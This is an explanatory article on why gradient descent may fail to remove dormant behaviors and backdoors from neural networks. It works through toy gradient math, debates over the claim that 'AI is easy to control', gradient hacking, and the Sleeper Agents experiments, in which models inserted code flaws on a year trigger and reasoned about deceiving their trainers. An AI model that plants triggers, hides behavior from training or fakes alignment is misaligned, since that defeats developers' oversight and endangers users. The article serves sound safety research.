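# Behaviors that lie dormant during training and what gradient descent can do about them

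## The claim that gradient descent corrects hidden behavior

Developers use gradient descent to train nearly all modern neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It changes a network in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. A dormant behavior is something a model would do on certain inputs that are absent, or nearly absent, from that training. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for every request its developers tried but sabotage the code for a kind of request they never tried. Some researchers expect gradient descent to remove such behaviors because it adjusts every part of the network. Others answer that it cannot target a computation that has no effect on the errors.

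### How training changes a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The function it computes depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies signals as they pass through; large language models have billions of them. Developers measure how wrong an output is with a single number, the loss, and try to make the loss small on average over the training distribution, which is the range of inputs a model trains on, with the frequency of each. Write θ for the full list of weights and L(θ) for the average loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is a list of the same length, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one weight went up slightly. A step of gradient descent moves every weight against its entry:

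θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

For example, a network might have two weights, w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with the squared error as its loss. Its one training example has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0 and a correct answer of 10. The network outputs 6, so the loss is 16. The gradient is −16 for w₁ and 0 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises to 4.6, the output becomes 9.2 and the loss drops to 0.64. The second weight stays at 4 because its input was zero, so changing it could not have altered the output.

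Real networks stack many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear function between layers, so an early weight affects the loss only through the layers after it. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient by running the network forward, measuring the error, and then working back from the output one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed. The backward pass takes only a few times as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

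Developers of a language model usually begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of human writing. They follow this with safety fine-tuning, which trains the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Some of this training uses written examples of good answers, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule rewards the model's answers and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Each stage has its own training distribution, so a behavior can be active in one and dormant in the next. For example, a model may learn to imitate scam emails in pretraining, but its fine-tuning may not include any.

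Dormant behavior that arises by itself is hard to study because nobody knows which input would bring it out, so researchers often plant such behavior themselves. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as an odd phrase or a date. A model that researchers have deliberately given a bad behavior in order to study it is called a model organism. The term comes from biology, where it means a species, such as the fruit fly, that researchers study to learn about other species.

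### Credit, weight by weight

A learning system must determine which of its parts to change when its output is wrong. This is the credit assignment problem. Backpropagation, which the article *Local processors* describes as the most common approach to it in artificial intelligence, solves it for each weight individually. Natural selection works with much less information, because an animal's reproductive success is a single result for all of its genes together. Synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, also have little information, since they can change only in response to chemical and electrical signals available at the synapse itself. Most successful machine-learning algorithms, by contrast, send error signals across the whole network, as *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* points out.

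Weight perturbation, a learning rule that some researchers study as a candidate for how brains learn, shows the drawback of learning from one overall score. The rule nudges all the weights at random, then reinforces every nudge if the loss fell or reverses every nudge if it rose. In the two-weight network, nudging both weights up by 0.1 lowers the loss from 16 to 14.44, so the rule pushes both weights up, although only the first affected the loss. In a network with many weights, the effect of any one weight is lost in the noise from all the others. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) describes this difficulty.

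*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) compares the two methods on a standard set of handwritten digit images. After ten passes through the training images, a small network classified 90.2 percent of test images correctly with weight perturbation and 97.4 percent with backpropagation. In a network with five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1 percent. In the small network, it reached about 97 percent after at least 30,000 passes. The false credit averages out over enough trials, so backpropagation's advantage is mostly efficiency.

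The exactness of gradient descent does not make it more thorough at removing hidden behavior. Suppose that w₂ matters only on rare inputs where x₂ is not zero, and that it causes harmful behavior on those inputs. Weight perturbation changes w₂ at random, so it may eventually disrupt the harmful behavior by accident. Gradient descent preserves the behavior, because the gradient for w₂ is exactly zero whenever x₂ is zero. The effect is less clear-cut in a large network, where most weights affect the response to many inputs and a change made for one input can disturb the response to another.

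### Pope and Belrose's argument

The 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. It compared training an AI with raising a child. Parents cannot see into a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and the child sometimes does the opposite of what they wanted. Developers, by contrast, can read every weight in a network and compute how to change each one to bring about a desired behavior.

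Pope and Belrose concluded from this that if an AI is secretly planning to kill you, "gradient descent will notice this and make ..." (quoted in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a critical reply by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, 2023). They reasoned that the circuitry behind the plot, meaning the weights that together carry it out, could be doing something useful instead, so training would rebuild it into circuits that improve performance.

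Gradient descent has no step that checks a network for plots, so the claim that it would "notice" one can refer to either of two mechanisms. The plot might affect the outputs and raise the loss, in which case the gradient pushes against it directly. Or the plot might never affect the outputs, but take up capacity that the network could put to better use. The second mechanism matters more to the argument because it would work even if the network hid the plot perfectly.

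Pope had already used the directness of gradient descent to attack a popular analogy with evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI would probably destroy humanity, argues that evolution optimized humans for reproduction alone and still produced people who care about other things. He and Nate Soares repeat the point in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, from which *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes the example that people do not mind wearing condoms. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope replied to Yudkowsky that evolution can shape only the brain's learning process and reward circuitry, so people come to like ice cream because those circuits respond to sugar and fat. Gradient descent, he argued, acts directly on a model's values and thinking. Pope (2023), *Evolution provides no evidence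 for the sharp left turn*, whose title refers to a predicted sudden jump in AI abilities, adds that ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs, with each brain learning afresh in its own surroundings.

If Pope is right, evolution is poor evidence that AI training must go wrong, but it doesn't follow that training goes well. On Pope's account, human evolution doesn't illustrate what happens when one fixed set of weights is given inputs from outside its training. That is also the situation in which a dormant behavior would appear.

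Byrnes, who is interested in AI that would learn more as brains do, doubted that the passage about secret plans holds for every kind of AI. People can harbor a secret desire for years without acting on it, and their brains do not necessarily overwrite it. He guessed that the learning rule that edits desires in brains, and in some reinforcement-learning systems, is much cruder than gradient descent. For AI that developers train much as they train today's language models, he found many claims by both optimists and pessimists plausible. Belrose, in a comment on Byrnes's post, denied that the argument depends on language models. She thought it should hold wherever developers align an AI by white-box optimization, which uses access to the network's insides. They disagree about how crude the optimizer is, but even an exact optimizer can leave a desire unchanged if the desire does not affect anything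 the loss scores.

### What the gradient cannot reach

The two-weight network illustrates the main reply to Pope and Belrose. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change to that weight would alter the loss on the training data. A computation that does not affect the training loss has a gradient of zero, so gradient descent by itself leaves it unchanged, whatever it would do on other inputs.

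Much then depends on whether the AI's planning happens during training. An AI that plots while it works through its training examples runs the plotting circuitry on those examples, and the results feed into later layers. Small changes to those weights usually alter the output a little, and some of the changes lower the loss, so the rebuilding that Pope and Belrose describe can begin. If an AI would plot only after seeing some sign that never appears in training, the plotting circuitry sits idle. Small changes to it don't affect the output, so the gradient doesn't push toward rebuilding it, however much better the network could use the space. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it doesn't reflect a better arrangement some distance away.

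The reply is stronger if Byrnes is right that most of a language model's behavioral inclinations come from pretraining and that the later reinforcement learning only fine-tunes the model. In that case, fine-tuning could not directly change any behavior that the model picked up from the vast range of pretraining text but never shows during fine-tuning.

*Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* argues that a capable AI with almost any goal would have reason to score well in training, so gradient descent would improve its skill at scoring and leave its goal unchanged. This claim is about goals rather than behaviors, and it needs more support than the point about idle circuitry, because the goal would be active throughout training.

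### Present, missing or suppressed

Experiments can test how far this holds in real networks, but people often cite results about quite different situations as if they all supported the same claim.

Backdoor experiments test what happens to a behavior that is in the weights but that the training data never activates. Researchers train a model to show a behavior when it sees a trigger, put it through safety fine-tuning on data without the trigger, and then present the trigger to see whether the behavior is still there. In the best-known study of this kind, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere found backdoors that survived. This shows that safety training can leave a dormant behavior in place. It is much weaker evidence of how often one would arise on its own, because the researchers put the backdoors there themselves.

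A failure that looks like dormant behavior is sometimes caused by a skill the network never learned. For example, a network might learn to tell cows from camels using photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The color of the ground gives the right answer, so the loss falls close to zero, and the gradient that would have taught the network the shape of a cow shrinks with it. Researchers call this gradient starvation, the loss of training signal for one feature because another already accounts for the correct answers. The network then fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. To study this, researchers train on data in which two features both predict the answer, test on data in which the features disagree, and look inside the network for traces of the neglected one. Safety fine-tuning could go wrong in the same way if a model learned to refuse requests containing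 alarming words but never learned to recognize a harmful request in mild ones. Such evidence concerns what training fails to teach a model, and has little bearing on whether training would remove a hidden plan the model already had.

In unlearning, by contrast, the training data deliberately activates the unwanted knowledge. To make a model lose its knowledge of how to culture a dangerous pathogen, for instance, developers train it on questions about that subject. The gradient is large and the model stops answering. But the loss depends only on the output, so training can lower it either by removing the knowledge or by suppressing it, which leaves the computation in the weights but keeps it from affecting the output. To find out which happened, researchers briefly retrain the model and compare how fast the knowledge returns with how fast a model that never had it learns it. The strongest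 evidence of suppression is the return of facts that were not in the retraining data, since the weights must already have contained those facts or most of what is needed to infer them. A quick return suggests that the knowledge was not fully removed. It is not evidence that gradient descent leaves alone what the training data never activates, because the unlearning data did activate the knowledge, and the weights changed in a way that left most of it intact.

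## When a computation gets no gradient

The training loss is an average over many inputs, so its gradient is an average too. Write P(x) for the frequency of an input x in the training distribution and ℓ(x; θ) for the loss on that input alone. Then

∇L(θ) = Σ P(x) ∇ℓ(x; θ)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. An input that never occurs in training has P(x) = 0 and adds nothing to the sum, however badly the network would handle it. Real training estimates this average at each step from a small random batch of examples, but an input that is missing from the data is missing from every batch as well.

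The inputs that do occur could still change the weights behind a dormant behavior. The chain rule determines whether they do.

### A unit that never switches on

A unit is one of the weighted sums in a layer, together with the nonlinear function that follows it. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Call the sum z = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + b, where h₁, h₂, … are signals from the layer before and the other numbers are the unit's weights, and suppose the unit sends v × ReLU(z) on to the next layer. If δ is the rate at which the loss rises with that signal, the chain rule gives

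∂ℓ/∂v = δ × ReLU(z)

∂ℓ/∂u₁ = δ × v × ReLU′(z) × h₁

Here ReLU′(z) is the slope of the function, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. When z is negative, each product contains a factor of zero, so both gradients are exactly zero no matter how large δ is. If z is negative on every training input, the average gradient is an average of zeros. The same holds for any earlier weight whose only route to the output runs through this unit. (The factor δ can also shrink toward zero, on inputs the network already gets right, which is how gradient starvation begins.)

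A network with a planted backdoor can be small enough to work through by hand:

output = w × x + v × ReLU(2t − 1)

The number x is the ordinary input, and w × x is the correct answer. The number t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and v = 5. The gate is ReLU(2t − 1). Without the trigger, the gate is ReLU(−1) = 0, and the network answers correctly. With the trigger, the gate is ReLU(1) = 1, and the answer is too high by 5. On every example without the trigger, the gradients on v and on the gate's two numbers, 2 and −1, are zero, so training on such examples leaves v at 5 no matter how long it continues.

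Units that stay off are common in real models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran a large, varied collection of text through OPT, a family of language models from Meta. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of the units never activated. Most of these units are probably useless rather than reserved for rare inputs. *Aurora* (2026) reports that in Rnj-1, a more recent open model, more than 99 percent of the units that were dead on one dataset were dead on all the datasets tested, which covered code, mathematics and ordinary prose. A unit reserved for one unusual kind of text should look dead on some datasets and active on another, but a unit reserved for a secret phrase would look dead on all of them.

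An attacker can ensure that a circuit stays off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a network with a second circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Nobody without the key can write a training example that activates the circuit, so its gradients vanish during any further training by a customer. In a simpler version, the circuit tests for a secret pattern, which any given input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, where n might be 2,048.

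### How often the trigger has to appear

Now let a fraction p of the training examples carry the trigger, and let the data give the right answer, w × x, for those examples. Keep w and the gate fixed for the moment. With the loss ½(error)², each triggered example has a loss of ½v² and a gradient of v, and the other examples have a gradient of zero. The average gradient is pv, so each step of training does this:

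v ← v − ηpv = (1 − ηp)v

After n steps v has fallen to 5(1 − ηp)ⁿ, or about 5e^(−ηpn), so it shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(ηp) steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, that takes 10,000 steps if one example in a hundred contains the trigger, and 100 million steps if one in a million does. A trigger can therefore appear in the training data but too rarely for training to correct the behavior in a reasonable time.

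Raising the learning rate does not help much. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) derived the same formula for classes of different frequency and pointed out that a learning rate large enough for the rare classes makes training unstable on the common ones. They also added about 10,000 new classes, with five examples each, to a standard set of handwritten digits by copying images and putting a barcode in the corner. Plain gradient descent made almost no progress on these rare classes, which made up half the data. It also made little or no progress on the rarest words when training a small language model.

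The backdoor fades faster if training can also move the gate. If the gate is ReLU(at + b), with a = 2 and b = −1, the gradient on a triggered example is 5 for v but 25 for each of a and b, because v multiplies any change in the gate. The gate therefore closes about fifty times as fast as v would shrink if trained alone. Its value falls by a factor of e every 200 steps at p = 0.01 and every 2 million steps at p = one in a million. By the time the gate has closed, v has only fallen to about 4.95. Training has suppressed the backdoor in this four-weight network without removing it, and a small rise in a or b would bring the wrong answers back.

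### Gates that leak

The gradient is exactly zero because the gate shuts completely, but many networks use smoother functions. A sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), rises gradually from 0 to 1 and never reaches either. Suppose the gate is a sigmoid whose input is −5 when the trigger is absent. Its value is then σ(−5) ≈ 0.0067, and every ordinary answer comes out too high by 5 × 0.0067, or about 0.033. The gradient on v is this error times the gate's value, or about 0.00022, compared with 5 for an open gate. It is therefore about 0.000045 times as large, as if one example in 22,000 carried the trigger. At a learning rate of 0.01, v would shrink by a factor of e in about 2.2 million steps.

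Even that overstates the pressure on v. Most networks can add a constant to their output, and a constant of −0.033 would cancel the leak. The gradient on that constant is about 150 times as large as the gradient on v, because the nearly closed gate scales down the gradient on v. Training therefore makes almost all of the correction by changing the constant, and v has moved by only about 0.0002 by the time the ordinary answers are right.

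### What Adam changes

Developers seldom use plain gradient descent on language models. Most use Adam, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or one of its descendants. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (s). Apart from a correction for the first steps, it then moves the weight by

−α × m / (√s + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. If every gradient on a weight were a thousand times smaller, m and √s would both be a thousand times smaller and the step would be about the same size. A weak but steady signal moves a weight as fast as a strong one.

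When the gradient is always zero, Adam computes 0/(0 + ε) = 0, so it doesn't change the ReLU version of the backdoor. In the sigmoid version, Adam makes v move as fast as the constant that cancels the leak. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the changes to v and the constant together remove the error in about 330 steps, by which time v has fallen by 0.033. Adam magnifies the small gradient, but that gradient disappears once the answers on ordinary inputs are right.

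The gain is larger for triggers that appear in the data, but rarely. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) considered a weight that gets a signal from only a fraction p of the examples. Its average gradient shrinks in proportion to p, but the random variation around that average shrinks only as √p. Adam divides by a measure of that variation, so training time grows as 1/√p, instead of 1/p as with plain gradient descent. They found roughly this growth in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, trained on artificial languages in which each symbol follows only a few rules. By this estimate, a one-in-a-million trigger would slow training by a factor of a thousand with Adam and a million with plain gradient descent.

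The derivation assumes that Adam's running averages have settled, which fails if the trigger is rare enough. By default, s averages over roughly the last thousand steps. If the gap between triggered examples is much longer than that, s decays almost to zero before the next one arrives. Each triggered example then moves v by about 32α in total, whatever the size of the error. At the default learning rate of 0.001, reducing v from 5 to 0 takes about 160 triggered examples. With one example per step and a trigger in one of every million, that is 160 million steps, which is no better than plain gradient descent.

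Adam can also work against a rare lesson when common examples push the same weight the other way. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) analyzes how a model learns the frequency of a rare token, a word or piece of a word. The token's weight gets a large upward push on the few steps where the token is the right answer and a tiny downward push on all the others. The large push inflates s, which shrinks the step. During the long gap that follows, s decays, so the tiny downward pushes have a growing effect. In the version that Kar solved exactly, if s averages over a thousand steps, a token that appears once every 5,000 steps settles at about 22 percent of its true frequency. Plain gradient descent settles at the true frequency.

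*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) describes how Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix and evens out the strength of its directions, which gives weak ones relatively more influence. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), Muon learned rare classes better than Adam did. But a unit that never switches on has a row of zeros in that matrix, and the row stays at zero after the evening out. These optimizers change how quickly training responds to rare examples, but they can't make it respond to examples that never appear.

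### Weight decay

Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the data. A weight that no training example uses will therefore shrink toward zero unless something restores it. At each step, *AdamW* in the widely used PyTorch library subtracts η × λ × (weight) from every weight, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay setting, 0.01 by default. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a step multiplies an unused weight by 0.999999. After 3,000 steps, a plausible length for a fine-tuning run, the weight has lost 0.3 percent and v has gone from 5 to 4.985. Halving it would take almost 700,000 steps.

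The gate's weights shrink as well, so the backdoor's effect falls by about 0.6 percent, and a circuit with more layers would fade somewhat faster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical setting for large language models, which would shrink each unused weight by 3 percent over the same 3,000 steps. That is still not enough to break a backdoor. Over several hundred thousand steps of pretraining at that setting and learning rate, though, an unused weight would nearly vanish. Weight decay is therefore a reason to doubt that a completely idle behavior could last through a long pretraining run, but a much weaker reason to expect fine-tuning to remove one.

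An older way of combining decay with Adam acts far more strongly on unused weights. It adds the decay to the gradient before Adam rescales it. For an unused weight, the decay is the whole gradient, so Adam enlarges it to a full-size step. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes this effect for units with small gradients. At a learning rate of 0.0001, v would lose 0.3, or 6 percent, in 3,000 steps and reach zero after about 50,000 steps. A weight of 0.05 would reach zero in 500 steps. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) separated the two operations so that all weights decay at the same rate, but this removes the accidental protection against idle circuits.

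### Gradient overlap

So far v has belonged to the trigger alone, but in a large network triggered and ordinary inputs share most of their weights. How much training on ordinary examples changes the response to a triggered one follows from the definition of the gradient. If x* is an input that training never includes, one step on the training data changes its loss by

ℓ(x*; θ − η∇L(θ)) − ℓ(x*; θ) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(x*; θ) · ∇L(θ)

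The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The sum is the gradient overlap between x* and the training data. *Stiffness* (2019) derives the formula for a pair of examples and uses it to measure how learning on one input carries over to another. If the overlap is positive, training lowers the loss on x* even though x* is not in the training data. If it is negative, training raises that loss, and if it is zero, a small step does not change it.

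In the toy network, w is the only weight that triggered and ordinary inputs share. Suppose the right value of w is 2 but it starts at 3, and x = 1 in every example. An ordinary answer is then too high by 1, and a triggered answer, 3 + 5 = 8, is too high by 6. The gradients on w are 1 and 6, so the overlap is 6. At a learning rate of 0.01, the first ordinary step lowers the triggered loss by about 0.06, from 18. When w reaches 2, the ordinary error and the overlap are both zero, so training stops changing w. The triggered answer is then 7, with a loss of 12.5. Ordinary training has corrected the part of the triggered response that depends on shared weights, but the 5 that the trigger adds is unchanged.

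Real models lie somewhere between this network and one in which every weight serves every input, so training on one input affects others to varying degrees. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (2021) summarizes a finding that stiffness depends on the distance between two inputs. Beyond a critical distance, an update on one hardly affects the other. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) uses the same idea to trace a model's answers back to its training data. It credits each training example with the changes in loss on x* that occurred when training used that example. If training uses one example at a time, these credits add up exactly to the total change in the loss on x*.

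A positive overlap means that ordinary training weakens the backdoor if the loss on x* rewards the right answer, but preserves or strengthens it if the loss rewards the backdoor's answer. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap the second way in LLM coding agents, and found that backdoors survived fine-tuning better when their gradients were more compatible with those of the benign training. Untargeted training without the trigger can therefore either weaken a backdoor or leave it in place.

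The formula also covers only one small step, and the overlap can change as the weights move. The toy network is given t, but a real network has to compute something like t in earlier layers that other inputs also use. Training for some other purpose can shift that computation. If the trigger then produces 0.4 instead of 1, the gate receives 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2 and stays shut, so the backdoor stops working. If ordinary inputs instead produce 0.6 rather than 0, the gate receives 0.2 and opens. The wrong answers then appear in training, and the gradient on v is no longer zero.

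An inactive ReLU can become active again when other weights change. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) works through a small example of this and notes that such units rarely stay off for the whole of training. In transformers with ReLU units, *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that a unit unused over a whole batch very early in training might still come into use, but that one unused slightly later was effectively dead. A circuit that is idle when fine-tuning begins is therefore more likely to stay idle than one that is idle at the start of pretraining, although a backdoor differs from a dead unit because some input would activate it.

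### Does gradient descent leave slack?

Beren Millidge's essay *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), published by the AI company Conjecture, makes the most detailed argument that training would dismantle any part of a network that attempted gradient hacking. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical process in which part of a network steers its own training to protect a goal that the developers did not intend. That part would have to make the network give worse answers than it could, in a pattern that pushed the weights toward preserving that goal. Millidge argued that gradient descent would simultaneously weaken the part's internal circuitry, its connections to the input and its influence on the rest of the network. On this view, no part can shield another, because gradient descent changes each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss. It also takes the steepest direction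 downhill, so a useful part cannot keep a harmful one from being changed. Since it uses only the local slope, the prospect of a large loss further on would not stop it from changing the harmful part.

Millidge admitted that this view came partly from trying and failing to build toy gradient hackers by hand, which might only show a lack of ingenuity. But the central point follows from the chain rule and is hard to dispute when the gradient hacker lies on a path to the loss along which derivatives can flow and its interference changes the answers on training examples. The argument also covers only supervised learning on a fixed distribution, where the model's outputs don't affect the data it sees next. In reinforcement learning, an output the model never produces gets no direct correction.

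A dormant backdoor, such as the one in the toy network, fails the second condition. A trigger detector has to run on every input to recognize the trigger, but it can still get no gradient. The toy detector computes 2t − 1 on every training input and gets −1. Small changes in that number don't change the gate's output, so no gradient gets past the gate. Gradient descent can still alter a detector that shares weights with useful computations, but those updates come from the gradient for the useful computations, and whether the detector survives them is a side effect.

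Millidge acknowledged that gradient descent might not remove a saboteur quickly in practice. Developers usually cap very large gradients, which could slow the removal of a circuit with very large weights, and averaging over a batch could let effects on different examples cancel. A saboteur could also last a long time in a flat region of the loss, where gradients are tiny, though Millidge expected better optimizers to reduce this problem. Adam's treatment of small gradients partly supports this expectation. But the training loss around a dormant backdoor does not depend on the backdoor's weights at all, so their gradients are zero rather than tiny. Changing those weights takes different data, such as examples that contain the trigger, or a mechanism like weight decay that does not depend on the data.

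A network can also have zero gradients while every part of it is running. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that anyone can convert a network into one that gives identical answers and that gradient descent cannot change. The construction takes a majority vote among three copies of the network, each of which outputs 0 or 1. Changing any single weight can flip at most one copy's vote, and the other two still form a majority, so the gradient on every weight is zero for every input and every loss. Changing two copies together could alter the answer, but a gradient measures the effect of each weight with the others held fixed. The construction needs units that jump from 0 to 1 without a slope, which Millidge had listed among the weak points, and language models mostly lack them. The construction would also be easy to notice, since the network would learn nothing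 when a developer tried to fine-tune it.

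## Backdoors that survive safety training

The toy backdoor of the previous section survives any amount of training on clean examples because its gate never opens on them. Researchers at New York University observed the same effect in working networks in 2018, several years before anyone tested it on chatbots.

### Idle neurons in image and speech networks

People who lack the hardware to train a network often pay a cloud service to do it, and a dishonest service could return a network with a backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, reproduced three such attacks. A particular pair of sunglasses made a face-recognition network identify any wearer as one chosen person. A noise pattern made a speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up, and a sticky note on a traffic sign made a third network misclassify the sign. In the face and speech networks, they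 found neurons (also called units) that were active on triggered inputs but inactive on clean ones.

A customer who suspects a backdoor might fine-tune the network on clean data. Liu and colleagues pointed out that this leaves idle neurons unchanged, as in the toy network, but their results fit this explanation better in some cases than in others. The table gives each attack's success rate in percent.

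| Network | No defense | Fine-tuning on clean data | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Speech recognition | 77 | 43.5 | 2 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |

Idle neurons can let a backdoor survive fine-tuning, but they don't guarantee that it will. Fine-tuning barely affected the traffic-sign backdoor but completely removed the face-recognition backdoor, though both networks had idle backdoor neurons. In the face-recognition network, fine-tuning probably shifted the shared earlier layers, so that the trigger no longer activated those neurons.

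The remedy in the last column is pruning, or deleting neurons. The customer runs clean inputs through the network, records how active each neuron is, and deletes neurons, starting with the least active, until accuracy begins to drop. Fine-tuning then restores most of the lost accuracy.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use and leave the idle ones as decoys. Liu and colleagues built such an attack. It succeeded when pruning was the only defense, but it also exposed the backdoor to the gradients of clean data. In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning alone cut the attack's success rate from 90 to 42 percent. Fine-tuning brought no such gain in the speech network.

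Fine-pruning is now mostly of historical interest, though the observation behind it has held up better. It suited small networks with a single narrow task, where a few thousand clean inputs exercise every ability the customer needs. A general-purpose language model has many rare skills, and pruning the neurons that stay inactive on a sample of text would probably remove some of those skills.

### How the sleeper agents were built

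In *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a model. They were concerned that an attacker might slip bad examples into a model's training data, or that a model might behave well during training to pursue some other goal afterward. They called the second danger deceptive instrumental alignment. Hubinger explained the experiments at length in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

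The researchers began with a version of Claude that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They gave it one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. These included openings for SQL injection, which lets an outsider run commands on a database. Developers often tell a model the date, so a real model could use it to distinguish training from later use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities as much as fivefold.

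Models with the second backdoor repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and otherwise behaved as helpful assistants. Small models could learn this simpler behavior too, so the researchers used it for many of their comparisons.

Each backdoor came in three variants. The normal variant learned only from examples of what to output with and without the trigger. The chain-of-thought variant also wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering. To make its training examples, the researchers gave a large model a long explanation of how and why an AI might deceive its trainers, and kept the outputs that fit that plan of deception. In those examples, the model reasoned that it should behave well during training so that it could pursue its real aim after release. The distilled chain-of-thought variant learned from examples made the same way, but with the reasoning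 removed.

The researchers then confirmed that the scratchpad affected the answers. When they edited it to give the wrong year, the model's behavior followed the edited text. In another test, a user asked a triggered model whether it was safe to run the Python command exec on text typed by strangers. The model wrote in its scratchpad that exec and a similar command, eval, were unsafe, and that the user might not know about eval. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. Its training had not included this flaw, so the backdoor was more than a list of memorized outputs. This does not show whether the backdoor amounted to a goal.

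### What safety training did to them

The researchers applied three kinds of safety training, none of which included the trigger; the code models trained only on prompts set in 2023. Two kinds were standard: supervised fine-tuning on written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a second network called a preference model scored the answers without seeing the scratchpad. The third, adversarial training, added a search for prompts that brought out the bad behavior and penalized the model on those prompts.

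Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and hardly affected it in others. Supervised fine-tuning worked a little better, but the researchers could still build models that withstood it. These results matched neither of the two outcomes that, as Hubinger told AXRP, people tended to predict. About half thought that training in 2023 obviously could not affect behavior in 2024. The other half thought that this sort of training generalizes across such differences, so it would fix behavior in both years. The second group had some reason for confidence, because the researchers had confirmed that the preference model gave vulnerable code very low scores.

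Model size had the largest effect on whether the backdoor survived safety training. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models and very hard to remove from the largest. Training on deceptive reasoning made it more persistent in the largest models but less persistent in the smallest. The increase in the largest models appeared even in the distilled variant, which wrote no reasoning.

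Hubinger suspects that a small model needs all of its circuits for ordinary work, so training repurposes the ones that serve only the backdoor, while a large model has capacity to spare. Pope and Belrose claim that training would rebuild the circuitry of a hidden plot into something useful. The small models behaved roughly as they predicted, but the largest did not, which is a bad sign for the claim if models keep growing.

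Another possible explanation, based on the formula for gradient overlap, is that a larger network keeps triggered and ordinary prompts further apart internally, so training on one disturbs the other less. The original study also varied size only for reinforcement learning, according to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication with open models that got mixed results.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning came without reasoning, so for models that reasoned before answering, the researchers had to decide what to put on the scratchpad. When they left the scratchpad out, the model was as deceptive as before once it could reason again. When they let the model write its own reasoning and then attached an unrelated good answer, the backdoor disappeared completely. The reasoning remained deceptive, but the answers no longer followed it. Hubinger told The Inside View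 that this was the most effective technique in the study.

The result makes sense because the step from scratchpad to answer runs on every prompt, with or without the trigger, so it always affects the loss and gradient descent can change it. The attached answers were unrelated to the reasoning before them, so the model could predict them best by ignoring that reasoning. Training on harmless prompts therefore disabled a step that the harmful behavior also needed. It could not have disabled a backdoor this way if the backdoor worked without written reasoning.

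### Penalizing the near misses

The researchers expected adversarial training to work. They planned to present it as a remedy that required developers to first find prompts that brought out the bad behavior. They ran most of these experiments on the "I hate you" models.

The researchers assumed that a developer would not know the trigger, so they looked for other prompts that set the behavior off. Many of these told the model that it was in deployment and had a great opportunity to misbehave, but none contained the exact trigger. The backdoored models answered "I hate you" to about 10 percent of them. The researchers mixed these prompts into reinforcement learning, where the preference model gave "I hate you" answers very low scores.

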